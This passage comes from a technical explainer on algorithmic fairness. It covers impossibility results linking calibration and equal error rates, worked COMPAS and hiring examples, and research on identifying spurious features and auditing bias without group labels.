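| Wrongly marked high risk (40% of all high-risk marks) | 221 | 169 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

The group with the higher base rate has more mistaken marks, and fewer people who do not reoffend to spread them over.

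A designer can choose which quantity differs between the groups. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to 28% while keeping the PPV at 60% would raise their false negative rate from 35% to 60%. Setting both error rates to 35% in both groups would give a PPV of 66% for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants, so a high-risk mark would be correct more often for Black defendants.

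### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that output a probability. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that truly negative people have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning the same for truly positive people.

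The two balance conditions are a version of equalised odds for scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

*Beyond Incompatibility*, a 2022 paper on trading these criteria off, gives a short proof. Let x be the average score of truly negative people and y the average score of truly positive people. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

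(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

With a base rate of 51%, this gives x = 1.04(1 − y). With 39%, it gives x = 0.64(1 − y). Both equations can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, there is only one equation and it has many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't separate people who reoffend from people who don't.

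The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies equally to a judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions. How close depends on how far the conditions are from holding exactly.

In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined six common fairness measures, including demographic parity, and found 12 combinations that can be satisfied together but would conflict if any of the other measures were added. None contains more than three measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria, however long, can certify a model as fair.

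### A correction that opened another gap

The adversarial method described earlier gives an example of the conflict in a model that researchers had deliberately corrected. Zhang and colleagues used it to bring the error rates for women and men on Census Income close together. Their published counts also give the model's precision, which is another name for PPV, and its selection rate, the share of each group that it marks as high earners:

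| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73.0% | 74.7% | 51.1% | 77.5% |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 25.4% | 11.8% | 21.9% |

Before the correction, a "high earner" prediction was right almost equally often for both sexes. Afterwards it was wrong for nearly half of the women who received it, but for fewer than a quarter of the men. A lender who noticed this would have reason to trust the prediction less for a woman. Equalising the error rates therefore replaced one bias with another. The gap in selection rates narrowed from 17.2 points to 10.0.

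Better training could not have avoided the gap in precision. Chouldechova's identity can be rearranged as:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − FNR)/FPR]

The left side is the number of correct "high earner" predictions for each wrong one. When error rates are equal, the last factor is the same for both sexes, so any difference must come from the base rates, which are 10.9% for women and 30.0% for men. Men should therefore have 3.5 times as many correct predictions per wrong one as women. The corrected model makes 1.04 correct predictions per wrong one for women and 3.45 for men, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio is slightly below 3.5 because the error rates are only nearly equal.

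Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how the two kinds of gap are related when neither is zero. For any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole:

gaps in scores + gaps in outcomes = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives)

"Gaps in scores" are differences between groups among people with the same true label, and "gaps in outcomes" are differences between groups among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and label. The last bracket depends only on the data, so a method that leaves the error unchanged can turn one kind of gap into the other but cannot reduce the total. A method that increases the error also increases the total.

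The identity also covers yes-or-no models if each prediction is treated as a score equal to the share of positives among the people who receive it. For the census counts, the total rises by 9% after the correction. Gaps in scores, which here reflect unequal error rates, fall from 34% of the total to 3%, and gaps in outcomes make up the rest. (Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in this sum, but here they are all in the same direction.) Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern when they tried methods from two fairness toolkits on the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase both the other kind and the total.

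More accurate predictions shrink the total, which is a reason to collect better features before adjusting anything. The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income in dollars, instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct such a case, in which both kinds of gap are zero even though the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect.

### Tolerating small gaps

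The theorems concern exact equality, which few practitioners need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement by letting the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs differ slightly. It counts the combinations of these rates, in whole percentage points, that satisfy the identity. With no tolerance there are 3,640, all with equal base rates. A tolerance of 10 points raises the count to 199,314.

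They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets, using 16 prediction tasks. For some tasks, such as predicting employment in New York with race as the attribute, they could meet all three requirements no matter how many people were selected. For others, no selection of any size met all three. One of these tasks involved a Ukrainian school exam with base rates of 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students.

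However, the search program had access to everyone's true label when it chose whom to select. The experiment shows that an acceptable set of people exists, but not that a model could find them from their features, as it would have to in practice.

The tolerance also matters a great deal at COMPAS's base rates. If the PPV is again 60% and the false negative rate 35%, and each is then allowed to differ by 5 points between the groups in the direction that brings the false positive rates closest together, those rates are 39% and 32%, still 7 points apart. With a tolerance of 10 points, all three requirements can be met.

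Bell and colleagues found that fairness criteria are easier to reconcile when fewer people are selected, and attribute this to the higher PPV that comes with selecting only the clearest cases. But a gap measured in percentage points can also shrink just because both rates fall. If the program marked so few defendants that it missed 90% of those who reoffend, with a PPV of 60% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 6.9% for Black defendants and 4.3% for white defendants. The gap would be within 5 points, but a Black defendant who would not reoffend would still be 1.6 times as likely to be marked as a white one. Approximate fairness is a sensible aim where base rates are close, but someone has to choose the tolerance and decide whether to measure differences or ratios.

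### Applying one criterion to scores and another to decisions

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) point out that a risk tool has two outputs, a score and a decision based on it. They require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the decision.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose that a program marks defendants as high risk with error rates of 35% in both groups. It gives high-risk defendants a score of 0.66 if they are Black and 0.54 if they are white, and gives everyone else 0.36 if they are Black and 0.26 if they are white. The scores are calibrated because each one equals the true rate of reoffending among the people who receive it. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 0.5 then makes errors at the same rate in both groups, without looking at anyone's race.

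Reich and Vijaykumar proved exactly when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates across groups. The features must be informative enough, and fewer such scores are possible when one type of error is far worse than the other. Their method starts with the most accurate scores available and adjusts them separately for each group, partly at random. On the COMPAS data, it removed the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

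They also simulated a lender using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. They wanted applicants who could pay to have the same chance of a loan regardless of education. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of such applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without. After the adjustment, it approved 72.7% of each group, and the lender's losses rose by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive features instead lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and led to larger losses.

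This result is consistent with Chouldechova's because, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge, the decisions must still have different predictive values. In the example above, 66% of the Black defendants marked high risk reoffend, compared with 54% of the white defendants. Anyone who considers that difference unfair will still object to the decisions.

### Changing the base rates

The theorems assume fixed base rates, but people can sometimes change their behaviour in response to a rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule by weighing the burden of complying against the consequences of how an algorithm will classify them.

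In their solution, an institution first equalises the classifier's error rates across the two groups, partly by randomising some decisions. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties attached to each classification until both groups comply at the same rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, every term on the right of the rearranged identity is the same for both groups, so predictive parity follows.

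The drawback is that identical decisions may have different consequences. A tax office might have to impose a larger fine on one group than on another for the same finding. Penn and Patty mention income-scaled penalties as a precedent. They also add two criteria: equal stakes, meaning that the same decision has the same consequences for everyone, and aligned incentives. They show that these two criteria cannot in general be combined with both equal error rates and predictive parity, though all four can hold in a broad set of circumstances.

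The approach also works only for outcomes that people choose, so a fine can change whether someone files a tax return but not whether they have a tumour. The approach does not help with a dataset of past cases, because everyone in it has already acted and the base rates are fixed.

### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Long argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. If that is right, the conflict between this criterion and the others poses no dilemma.

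A calibrated tool that applies one cutoff to everyone will generally have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. Equalising the false positive rates requires different cutoffs for the two groups, so in the COMPAS case a court would have to release some Black defendants while detaining white defendants with the same estimated risk. Long thinks a cutoff should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher cutoff for them, but that justification doesn't depend on base rates.

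In the central example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. In section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher applies the same standards to both, and 80% of the B grades are correct in each section.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| B grades that should have been an A | 2 | 4 |
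| Share of A papers wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 who wrongly received a B can complain about the mistake. But according to Long, this student has no reason to wish to have been in section 1, where the same teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, it gives nobody grounds to complain of unfair treatment, so it is not in itself unfair.

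If a city gave people at high risk of rearrest money instead of jail time, equal false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for Black applicants. Some Black applicants would then get nothing while white applicants at the same risk were paid.

The grading example assumes, without saying so, that A papers in section 2 look more like B papers. Otherwise, a teacher who applies the same standards to every paper would not misgrade them more often. This may be an accident in a classroom, but in the COMPAS case, Black defendants who will not reoffend may look riskier because they have more previous arrests, and the number of arrests depends partly on where the police patrol. The unequal rates then result from a fault in the data. Long accepts this, and argues that scores calibrated to arrests may be miscalibrated to actual offending. On this view, the remedy is to correct the measurement,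 which need not make false positive rates equal.

False positive rates can also matter because of their effects. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants rated high-risk a longer penalty than those rated low-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two demographic groups is the extra length multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, an extra 100 days for a high-risk rating would mean that Black defendants who do not reoffend receive an average of 21 more days than white defendants who do not reoffend. Long concedes that the harm to a community may grow faster than the number of its members needlessly in jail, and that this could justify a higher cutoff for that community.

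The argument shows that unequal false positive rates do not prove unfair treatment. It does not establish that calibration is enough, and Long also denies that it is. Other philosophers favour different criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden regards calibration within groups as the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. Lily Hu replies that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every other group those people belong to, unless the score is perfectly accurate. Babic and Johnson King use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group. COMPAS does badly by that measure, because ProPublica's error rates and the base rates imply about 15 false positives for every 10 false negatives among Black defendants, and about 8 for every 10 among white defendants.

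Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions calibration as a fairness criterion, arguing that nobody thinks a lack of it makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts the whole approach of judging fairness by statistical criteria, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. The philosophical debate has therefore not produced a single criterion that everybody accepts.

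### Unequal errors from clean data

The results so far concern conflicts between criteria, but *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) examines whether a single criterion, equal error rates across groups, can be met without loss. It identifies three obstacles that do not depend on biased records.

One is that some groups can be harder to predict. Suppose that a disease has ambiguous symptoms in a fifth of the population, so that even the best possible model is wrong about 20% of them, while it can diagnose everyone else perfectly. That model has an overall error rate of 4%. To equalise the error rates, it would have to start misdiagnosing 20% of everyone else, which would raise the overall rate to 20%. Than proves a general version. For any model whose error rate is no higher outside the hard group than inside it:

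overall error ≥ ε × (lowest possible error in the hard group)

ε is the error rate outside the hard group divided by the rate inside it, so the two rates are equal when ε = 1. The only way to equalise them without harming anyone is to make the hard cases easier, for instance with a better medical test.

Another obstacle is limited data. In a simple example, two groups each contain 100 equally common types of people, and each type has a fixed correct label. A model memorises the types it has seen and guesses the rest. If it learns from 1,000 error-free records and one group makes up 10% of the population, it misses about 37% of that group's types. Its error rate is then about 18% for that group and below 0.01% for the other. With 5,000 records, the smaller group's error rate falls to about 0.3%. More data can therefore solve this problem, although it could not help with the ambiguous symptoms.

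Than's formal theorem about limited data does not show that unequal error rates are unavoidable, so it proves less than the accompanying text suggests. According to the theorem, for any learning method there is some error-free task on which the expected ratio of the groups' error rates is at least ¼. Perfect equality is a ratio of 1, which satisfies this bound. The example above better supports the claim that inequality is unavoidable, though only for one simple model.

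The third obstacle is a model that is too simple. If a test score predicts job performance differently in two groups, a model with a single cutoff will make more mistakes in at least one of them, however many accurate records it is trained on. A more flexible model could remove the gap.

An auditor who finds unequal error rates therefore cannot conclude that the training data are biased. The remedy might be more records from one group, better features or a different model. Reweighting or relabelling accurate records could do harm.

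### One attribute, three corrections

These results affect anyone who asks for a dataset to be corrected for sex or race. If the records in the hiring example from the start are accurate, 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women can do the job. A model recommends 50 men, 40 of whom are capable. It misses 20% of the capable men and recommends 20% of the men who can't do the job. The table shows what different fairness criteria require for the women.

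| Criterion | Women recommended | Capable | Not capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity, missing 20% of capable women | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Equalised odds | 38 | 24 | 14 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | At most 30 | At least 20 |

Under predictive parity, a manager can trust a recommendation equally for men and women, but a man who cannot do the job is more than twice as likely to be recommended as a woman who cannot. Equalised odds removes that difference, but then only 63% of the recommended women are capable, against 80% of the men. Under demographic parity, the firm recommends equal numbers of men and women, which would be easier to defend if it doubted its records of who is capable.

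The methods in the earlier sections target different fairness criteria, so the user still has to choose one. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing targets demographic parity, while adversarial training targets equalized odds if the adversary receives the true label. A developer who specifies only "sex" as the bias to remove gets whichever criterion the chosen method targets.

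## Why data alone cannot say what the bias is

Choosing between fairness criteria presupposes that someone has already named an attribute. Many researchers would like to skip that step and have software discover the bias in the data. The general argument against this has four premises:

1. A correction must weaken some patterns in a dataset and keep others, because a dataset without patterns is useless for prediction.
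2. Which patterns to weaken depends partly on how the data arose, for instance on whether a feature influenced the label or merely accompanied it.
3. Different histories can produce exactly the same data.
4. Testing for every possible bias does not avoid the problem, because no finite list of tests covers every difference between two groups.

If all four premises hold, a correction method needs something besides the dataset, which could be a fact about where the records came from, an assumption or a person's decision. Mathematicians have proved versions of the last two, though the theorems establish less than people sometimes conclude from them.

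### One table, two causal stories

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, begin with a dataset that has two features and a label, each of which is 0 or 1. Half the records come from one source and half from another, such as two hospitals, but nobody recorded which record came from where. (The research literature calls such sources "environments".)

In one causal story, the first feature influences the label, and the two match 75% of the time in both sources. The label then influences the second feature, and those two match 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. The second feature is spurious because how well it predicts the label depends on the source.

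In the opposite story, the first feature is spurious. The label copies the second feature 85% of the time in both sources, and the first feature copies the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

When the sources are mixed, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time in both stories. Both features match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the records. The other combinations also come out the same:

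| Which features match the label | Mixed data, either story | Second feature spurious: source 1 | Source 2 | First feature spurious: source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Only the first | 0.1125 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Only the second | 0.2125 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

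A learning algorithm given only features and labels has only the mixed column to work with. Any rule for picking out the spurious feature gives the same answer in both stories, so it is wrong in one of them. More records would not help, because these figures are exact proportions, not estimates. Noting each record's source would resolve the ambiguity, because only one of the two features matches the label equally often in both sources.

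### The same test with coloured digits

Lin and colleagues turned the two stories into image datasets, using handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the usual version, Coloured MNIST, the digit's shape is the genuine feature and its colour is spurious. Their new version swaps the roles. In both training sets, colour matches the label about 85% of the time and shape about 75%. In the test images, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time. A model that relies on shape should therefore score about 75% when colour is spurious and 10% when shape is spurious. A model that relies on colour should score about 10% when colour is spurious and 85% when shape is spurious.

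| Method | Has the true sources? | Test accuracy, colour spurious | Test accuracy, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the genuine feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced EIIL, which infers groups from a first model's predictions. It works best when the first model relies on the spurious feature. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so EIIL learns to ignore colour in both, which is right for only one of them. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features from which the same classifier is best in every data source. It did well on both datasets because the researchers supplied the sources.

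### The general theorem

The example generalizes. Lin and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that for any such dataset mixing genuine and spurious features, there is another division of the features that counts at least one spurious feature as genuine and generates exactly the same joint distribution of features and labels.

With one feature of each kind, the proof rests on a basic rule of probability:

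P(V, U, Y) = P(U) × P(Y | U) × P(V | U, Y)

Read from left to right, the right-hand side gives a way to generate the data in a different causal order. First draw the spurious feature, then a label that depends on it, then the genuine feature. Each draw needs only a random number. For example, if 85% of red digits have label 1, a red digit gets label 0 when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.15, and label 1 otherwise. When there are several genuine features, the proof swaps only one of them.

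The theorem guarantees that an alternative explanation fits the pooled data, but that explanation may be implausible. For photographs of birds, the alternative is that the background determines the species. People reject this because they know how photographs are taken, which they didn't learn from the dataset. In the hiring example, by contrast, prejudiced managers and unequal training are both plausible explanations.

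Lin and colleagues compare their theorem to a result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues on disentangled representations. Researchers in that field try to recover separate underlying factors, such as an object's colour and size, from unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the models and the data. For example, if a and b are independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution, then so are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The same data could have been built from either pair, so nothing in the data identifies a and b as the real factors.

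### What extra information resolves the ambiguity

Lin and colleagues prove that when the exact sources are unknown, another variable Z, such as the time or place of each observation, can replace them if it meets two conditions. In both conditions, H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier for audits.

- Once the genuine features are known, Z adds nothing about the label: H(Y | V, Z) = H(Y | V).
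- For every spurious feature U, some way of splitting the records by Z changes how U relates to the label, so H(Y | U) is greater than H(Y | U, split).

Under further technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the ZIN method to find the genuine features. The signal can be weak. In the case where the second feature is spurious, knowing its value leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label, and also knowing the source reduces this only to 0.595.

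Calculating Z from the training features and labels does not work in general. An unrestricted calculation could put all the positive records in one group and all the negative ones in the other, and the genuine features would then violate the first condition. Lin and colleagues count EIIL as an unrestricted calculation because it can assign each record to a group independently.

Their experiments show how much ZIN's results depend on the choice of Z. They trained models to recognise smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using data arranged so that gender predicted smiling. Standard training scored 47.6% in the worst test setting. ZIN did not receive gender, but it could use other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. It also scored 47.6% with one annotation, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which did receive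 gender, scored 75.0%. In another experiment, they trained models to classify land cover from satellite data, then tested them on data from Africa, which the training data did not include. ZIN scored 66.1% when Z was location but 62.5% when it was climate, probably because climate helps to predict land cover directly and so breaks the first condition.

Choosing Z therefore requires some knowledge of how the label arises, but much less than naming the spurious feature does. For example, someone can know that a photograph's date doesn't affect what it shows without knowing which patterns changed over time.

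### Genuine does not mean fair

Lin and colleagues define genuine features as the direct causes of the label. Even a method that identified these features perfectly would not necessarily remove unfairness. If managers reject women because they are women, sex is a direct cause of the label "hired", and the method would keep it as a genuine feature.

Lin and colleagues' theorem is only about how the records arose, which better records could in principle show. Whether a firm should compensate for earlier unequal training is a separate moral question.

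### When the sources are known but too similar

Recording the sources may not be enough either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse methods that receive the source of every record. In their main model, a spurious feature that relates to the label in the same way in every source is impossible to detect, however many records there are. When the sources do differ, the number of records needed from each one is proportional to:

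k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

In the formula, d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number of those that are genuine, E is the number of sources, and γ measures how much the spurious features vary between sources. Halving γ quadruples the number of records needed, so a few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones. The formula assumes that the sources differ along every spurious dimension. With ten spurious dimensions, that requires at least eleven sources, although fewer may be enough if the spurious features follow a simpler pattern.

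Computing time can be another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which an exhaustive search finds the genuine direction from a manageable number of records. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a related problem that they assume no fast algorithm can solve. The result is worst-case and depends on that unproved assumption. In their simulations, which did not use the constructed datasets, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many records as exhaustive search.

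They also describe cases that fast methods can handle. They say Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST roughly fit these cases, because each has a few spurious signals that change strongly between sources. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data with many subtle biases.

### Identification without named groups

Later work has tried to choose Z without a person. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method that searches the input for features unrelated to the label and uses them to split the records. Tan and colleagues prove that TIVA finds the genuine features if such unrelated features exist and if every spurious feature's link with the label changes with them.

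The proof also assumes faithfulness, which means that two variables are unrelated in the data only if the causal structure makes them so, never because effects happen to cancel out. This assumption rules out the alternative explanations in Lin and colleagues' theorem. It is common in research on causality, but it can fail in ordinary situations.

Suppose that two managers each hire half of their applicants, but one follows a skills test closely and the other almost ignores it. The manager's identity is then unrelated to whether an applicant is hired, so TIVA could use it as a neutral feature. Because the link between test scores and hiring would differ between the two managers, TIVA could discard the test as spurious, even though it is a real cause of hiring decisions. The data can be used to check whether a feature is unrelated to the label, but may not show whether that is because effects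 cancel out.

TIVA's results were mixed. In the worst setting of the smiling test, the version that learns new features from the input scored 60.3% and the version that selects existing features scored 45.7%, compared with 47.6% for standard training. Both did slightly better than ZIN on land cover, at about 68%. But in the hardest of six simulations, both scored about 34% in the worst setting, compared with 64.7% for ZIN and 59.4% for EIIL.

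*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) studies the same problem for data in the form of networks. In one example, the spurious part of a network predicts the label better than the genuine part in one source and worse in the other. When the sources are mixed, both parts predict the label equally well. Two methods that try to infer the sources did worse than standard training. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that the strengths of the two correlations are consistent across sources.

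### Do neural networks have the right preferences?

The theorem holds for every dataset of this kind, so saying that real data are not worst cases does not refute it. A better reply is that neural networks do not treat all explanations equally. They tend to learn some features sooner than others, and if the features they learn first are usually the spurious ones, a method can exploit this without anyone naming the bias.

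Creager and colleagues' results support this reply. On Waterbirds, the bird photographs, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. On a large set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the labels. EIIL still depended on some group labels for the comments, because the researchers chose every method's settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better when the first model had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour early on.

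The researchers also tested when the method fails, by varying the share of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST. When more than 20% were wrong, colour predicted the recorded label better than shape. The first model relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat invariant risk minimisation given the true sources. When fewer than 10% were wrong, shape was the better predictor. Standard training then did well, but EIIL failed because it treated shape, the genuine feature, as the one to ignore. EIIL worked at every level of error when the researchers replaced the first model with one that used only colour, but to build that model they had to know that colour was the problem.

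A network's preferences thus act as an unstated assumption about which features are spurious. The assumption is often good for photographs, since backgrounds tend to be easier to recognise than species. It is less reliable for decisions about people. For example, whether an applicant for a driving job has a licence is easy to learn from a table, but it is also a legitimate reason to hire or reject them.

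### Why no finite list of checks is complete

*The Pokémon Theorem*, by Daniel Matsui Smola and Alex Smola, proves that no finite list of checks can, in general, cover every difference between two groups in a dataset. Trying to check for every difference is therefore not a general substitute for identifying the biased pattern.

Most of the criteria they consider compare an average. Demographic parity, for example, compares the average of a quantity that is 1 for people whom the model selects and 0 for everyone else. A finite list of such criteria fixes a finite number of averages, and two groups can agree on all of them and still differ. Here are the test scores of two groups of 100 job applicants:

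| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Group B | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |

The average score is 2.5 in both groups, and a firm that hires everyone with a score of at least 3 hires half of each. If the firm later hires only people who score 4, it hires 25% of group A and 35% of group B.

Adding the share with a score of 4 to the list would reveal this difference. With only four possible scores, three suitable checks are enough to prove that two groups have the same distribution. With finer scores, the checks can miss other differences. Each check puts one condition on how the groups' shares may differ, and the shares must also add up to 100%, so m checks give m + 1 conditions. If the scores fall into m + 2 bands, there are more bands than conditions, and the shares can always differ in some way that passes every check.

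The formal version describes each person by a long, possibly infinite, list of numbers calculated from their features. The theorem requires a list detailed enough that two groups have the same average list only if their features have the same distribution. Let δ be the difference between the groups' average lists. A criterion is then a set of weights v, and the gap it measures is the weighted sum of the entries in δ, written ⟨v, δ⟩. If the groups differ but satisfy m criteria, then:

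⟨v₁, δ⟩ = … = ⟨vₘ, δ⟩ = 0, but δ ≠ 0

Now use the difference itself as a new criterion, scaled to length 1, so that v = δ/‖δ‖. This gives:

⟨v, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖ > 0

The new criterion measures a gap between the groups, so they violate it. This is nearly a truism, since groups that differ must differ in some respect. The counting argument is more informative because it shows that any given list can miss such a difference.

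### How fast the remainder shrinks

Longer lists still help. Smola and Smola prove that the best m criteria are the m directions in which the two groups' pooled data vary most. The largest difference that can remain after the groups satisfy them is:

R × λₘ₊₁ʳ

Here λₘ₊₁ is the variance of the data in the next direction, and r and R limit how much of the groups' difference can lie in directions with little variance. The values r = ½ and R = 2 work for any two groups. If the variances fall in proportion to j^(−α), where j is a direction's rank, the worst-case remainder falls in proportion to m^(−αr). With α = 2 and r = ½, doubling the number of criteria halves this remainder, but no finite number brings it to zero.

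On real data, a modest number of criteria covered most of the difference between groups. In Census Income, the best 12 left 10% of the squared difference between men and women, or about a third of the difference itself. Reaching 10% took two criteria for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data and 30 for white and non-white people in Californian income data. However, these criteria are abstract combinations of features, not familiar requirements such as equal error rates.

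In another experiment, closer to what an auditor might do, Smola and Smola matched the groups so that the average of every feature was exactly equal. A statistical test still detected a difference between the groups in all three datasets.

### Scrubbing the features instead

If no list of checks is complete, the data can be made fair for every possible model only by losing everything useful, as Smola and Smola show. Fairness for every model would require removing all differences between the groups, so features would need the same distribution in both groups overall, and also among people with the same true label. If the base rates differ, features that meet both conditions carry no information about the label.

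The chest X-ray calculation by He and colleagues, described earlier, showed this for the average of a linear score. The new theorem covers entire distributions, and therefore nonlinear models too, but only when both conditions hold. The abstract's broader claim, that scrubbing out group information also scrubs out "all predictive signal", is not true of demographic parity alone. In the earlier hiring example, the firm could recommend 50 people of each sex and still include every capable applicant.

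Approximate fairness leaves room for prediction. For a yes-or-no decision, the limit in each group is:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ (ε + ρ) / |difference in base rates|

The left side measures how informative the decisions are. On the right, ε is the gap in selection rates between the groups, and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

The model that satisfied equalised odds in that example lies exactly on this limit. It recommended 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the others, so the left side is 60 points. The base rates differ by 20 points, so ε + ρ must be at least 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The model recommended 50 men and 38 women, a gap of 12, with no gap in error rates.

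The firm could halve this gap by rejecting a random half of the applicants without using the model. It would then recommend 25 men and 19 women, but the decisions would be only half as informative. No other rule with a total gap this small could keep more information. Smola and Smola prove that such random mixing reaches every point on the limit up to the most informative decisions that have equal error rates. To go beyond that point, a decision-maker must accept unequal error rates.

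### Whether every difference is a possible unfairness

The Pokémon theorem shows that any list can miss some difference between groups. Concluding that any list can also miss some unfairness requires assuming that every difference in the groups' data is potentially unfair, which is doubtful.

Smola and Smola built a criterion from the difference between men and women in the Census Income dataset, and it correlated most with hours worked. Unequal hours may reflect unequal childcare or free choice, and a lender might have good reason to consider hours in either case. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people affected, so someone must still make the choice that an exhaustive checklist was meant to avoid.

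The premise also does not clearly distinguish a dataset from a model. A lender that gives every applicant the same loan on the same terms satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, however much the applicants' features differ. A short list of criteria may cover everything that matters for one model with a fixed purpose. The theorem matters more to someone who publishes a corrected dataset without knowing how others will use it, because a later user may introduce a new cutoff, as the firm did when it began to require a score of 4.

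Identical distributions do not guarantee fairness either. If managers give women lower ratings than equally able men, and the women who apply are more able on average, the two groups' recorded ratings could match exactly. The ratings would then satisfy every criterion that compares them, even though each woman's rating was too low.

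## Methods that guess the bias

If nobody has recorded which group each record belongs to, a method can try to guess. The previous section showed that no way of guessing from the data alone works for every dataset, so each method relies on an assumption about what biases look like. Most methods then apply a familiar correction, such as giving more weight to the records that seem to go against the bias. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) describes software for comparing such methods on images. The software includes seven methods that need no bias labels, six of which use a second model to capture the bias.

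Researchers usually test these methods on the image benchmarks Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. CelebA's test images include 9,767 women who are not blond but only 180 blond men, so a network that uses gender to guess hair colour can fail on blond men with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

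A record is "bias-aligned" if the spurious feature points to the correct label, like a waterbird on water, and "bias-conflicting" if it points to the wrong one, like a waterbird on land.

### Networks learn the bias first

Just Train Twice, or JTT, dates from 2021 and has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only briefly. On CelebA, one pass through the data is enough.
2. List the training records that this network gets wrong.
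3. Train a new network with extra weight on the listed records.

The assumption is that networks learn biased patterns before genuine ones. If so, the first network will rely on the bias, and most of the records it gets wrong will be ones that conflict with the bias.

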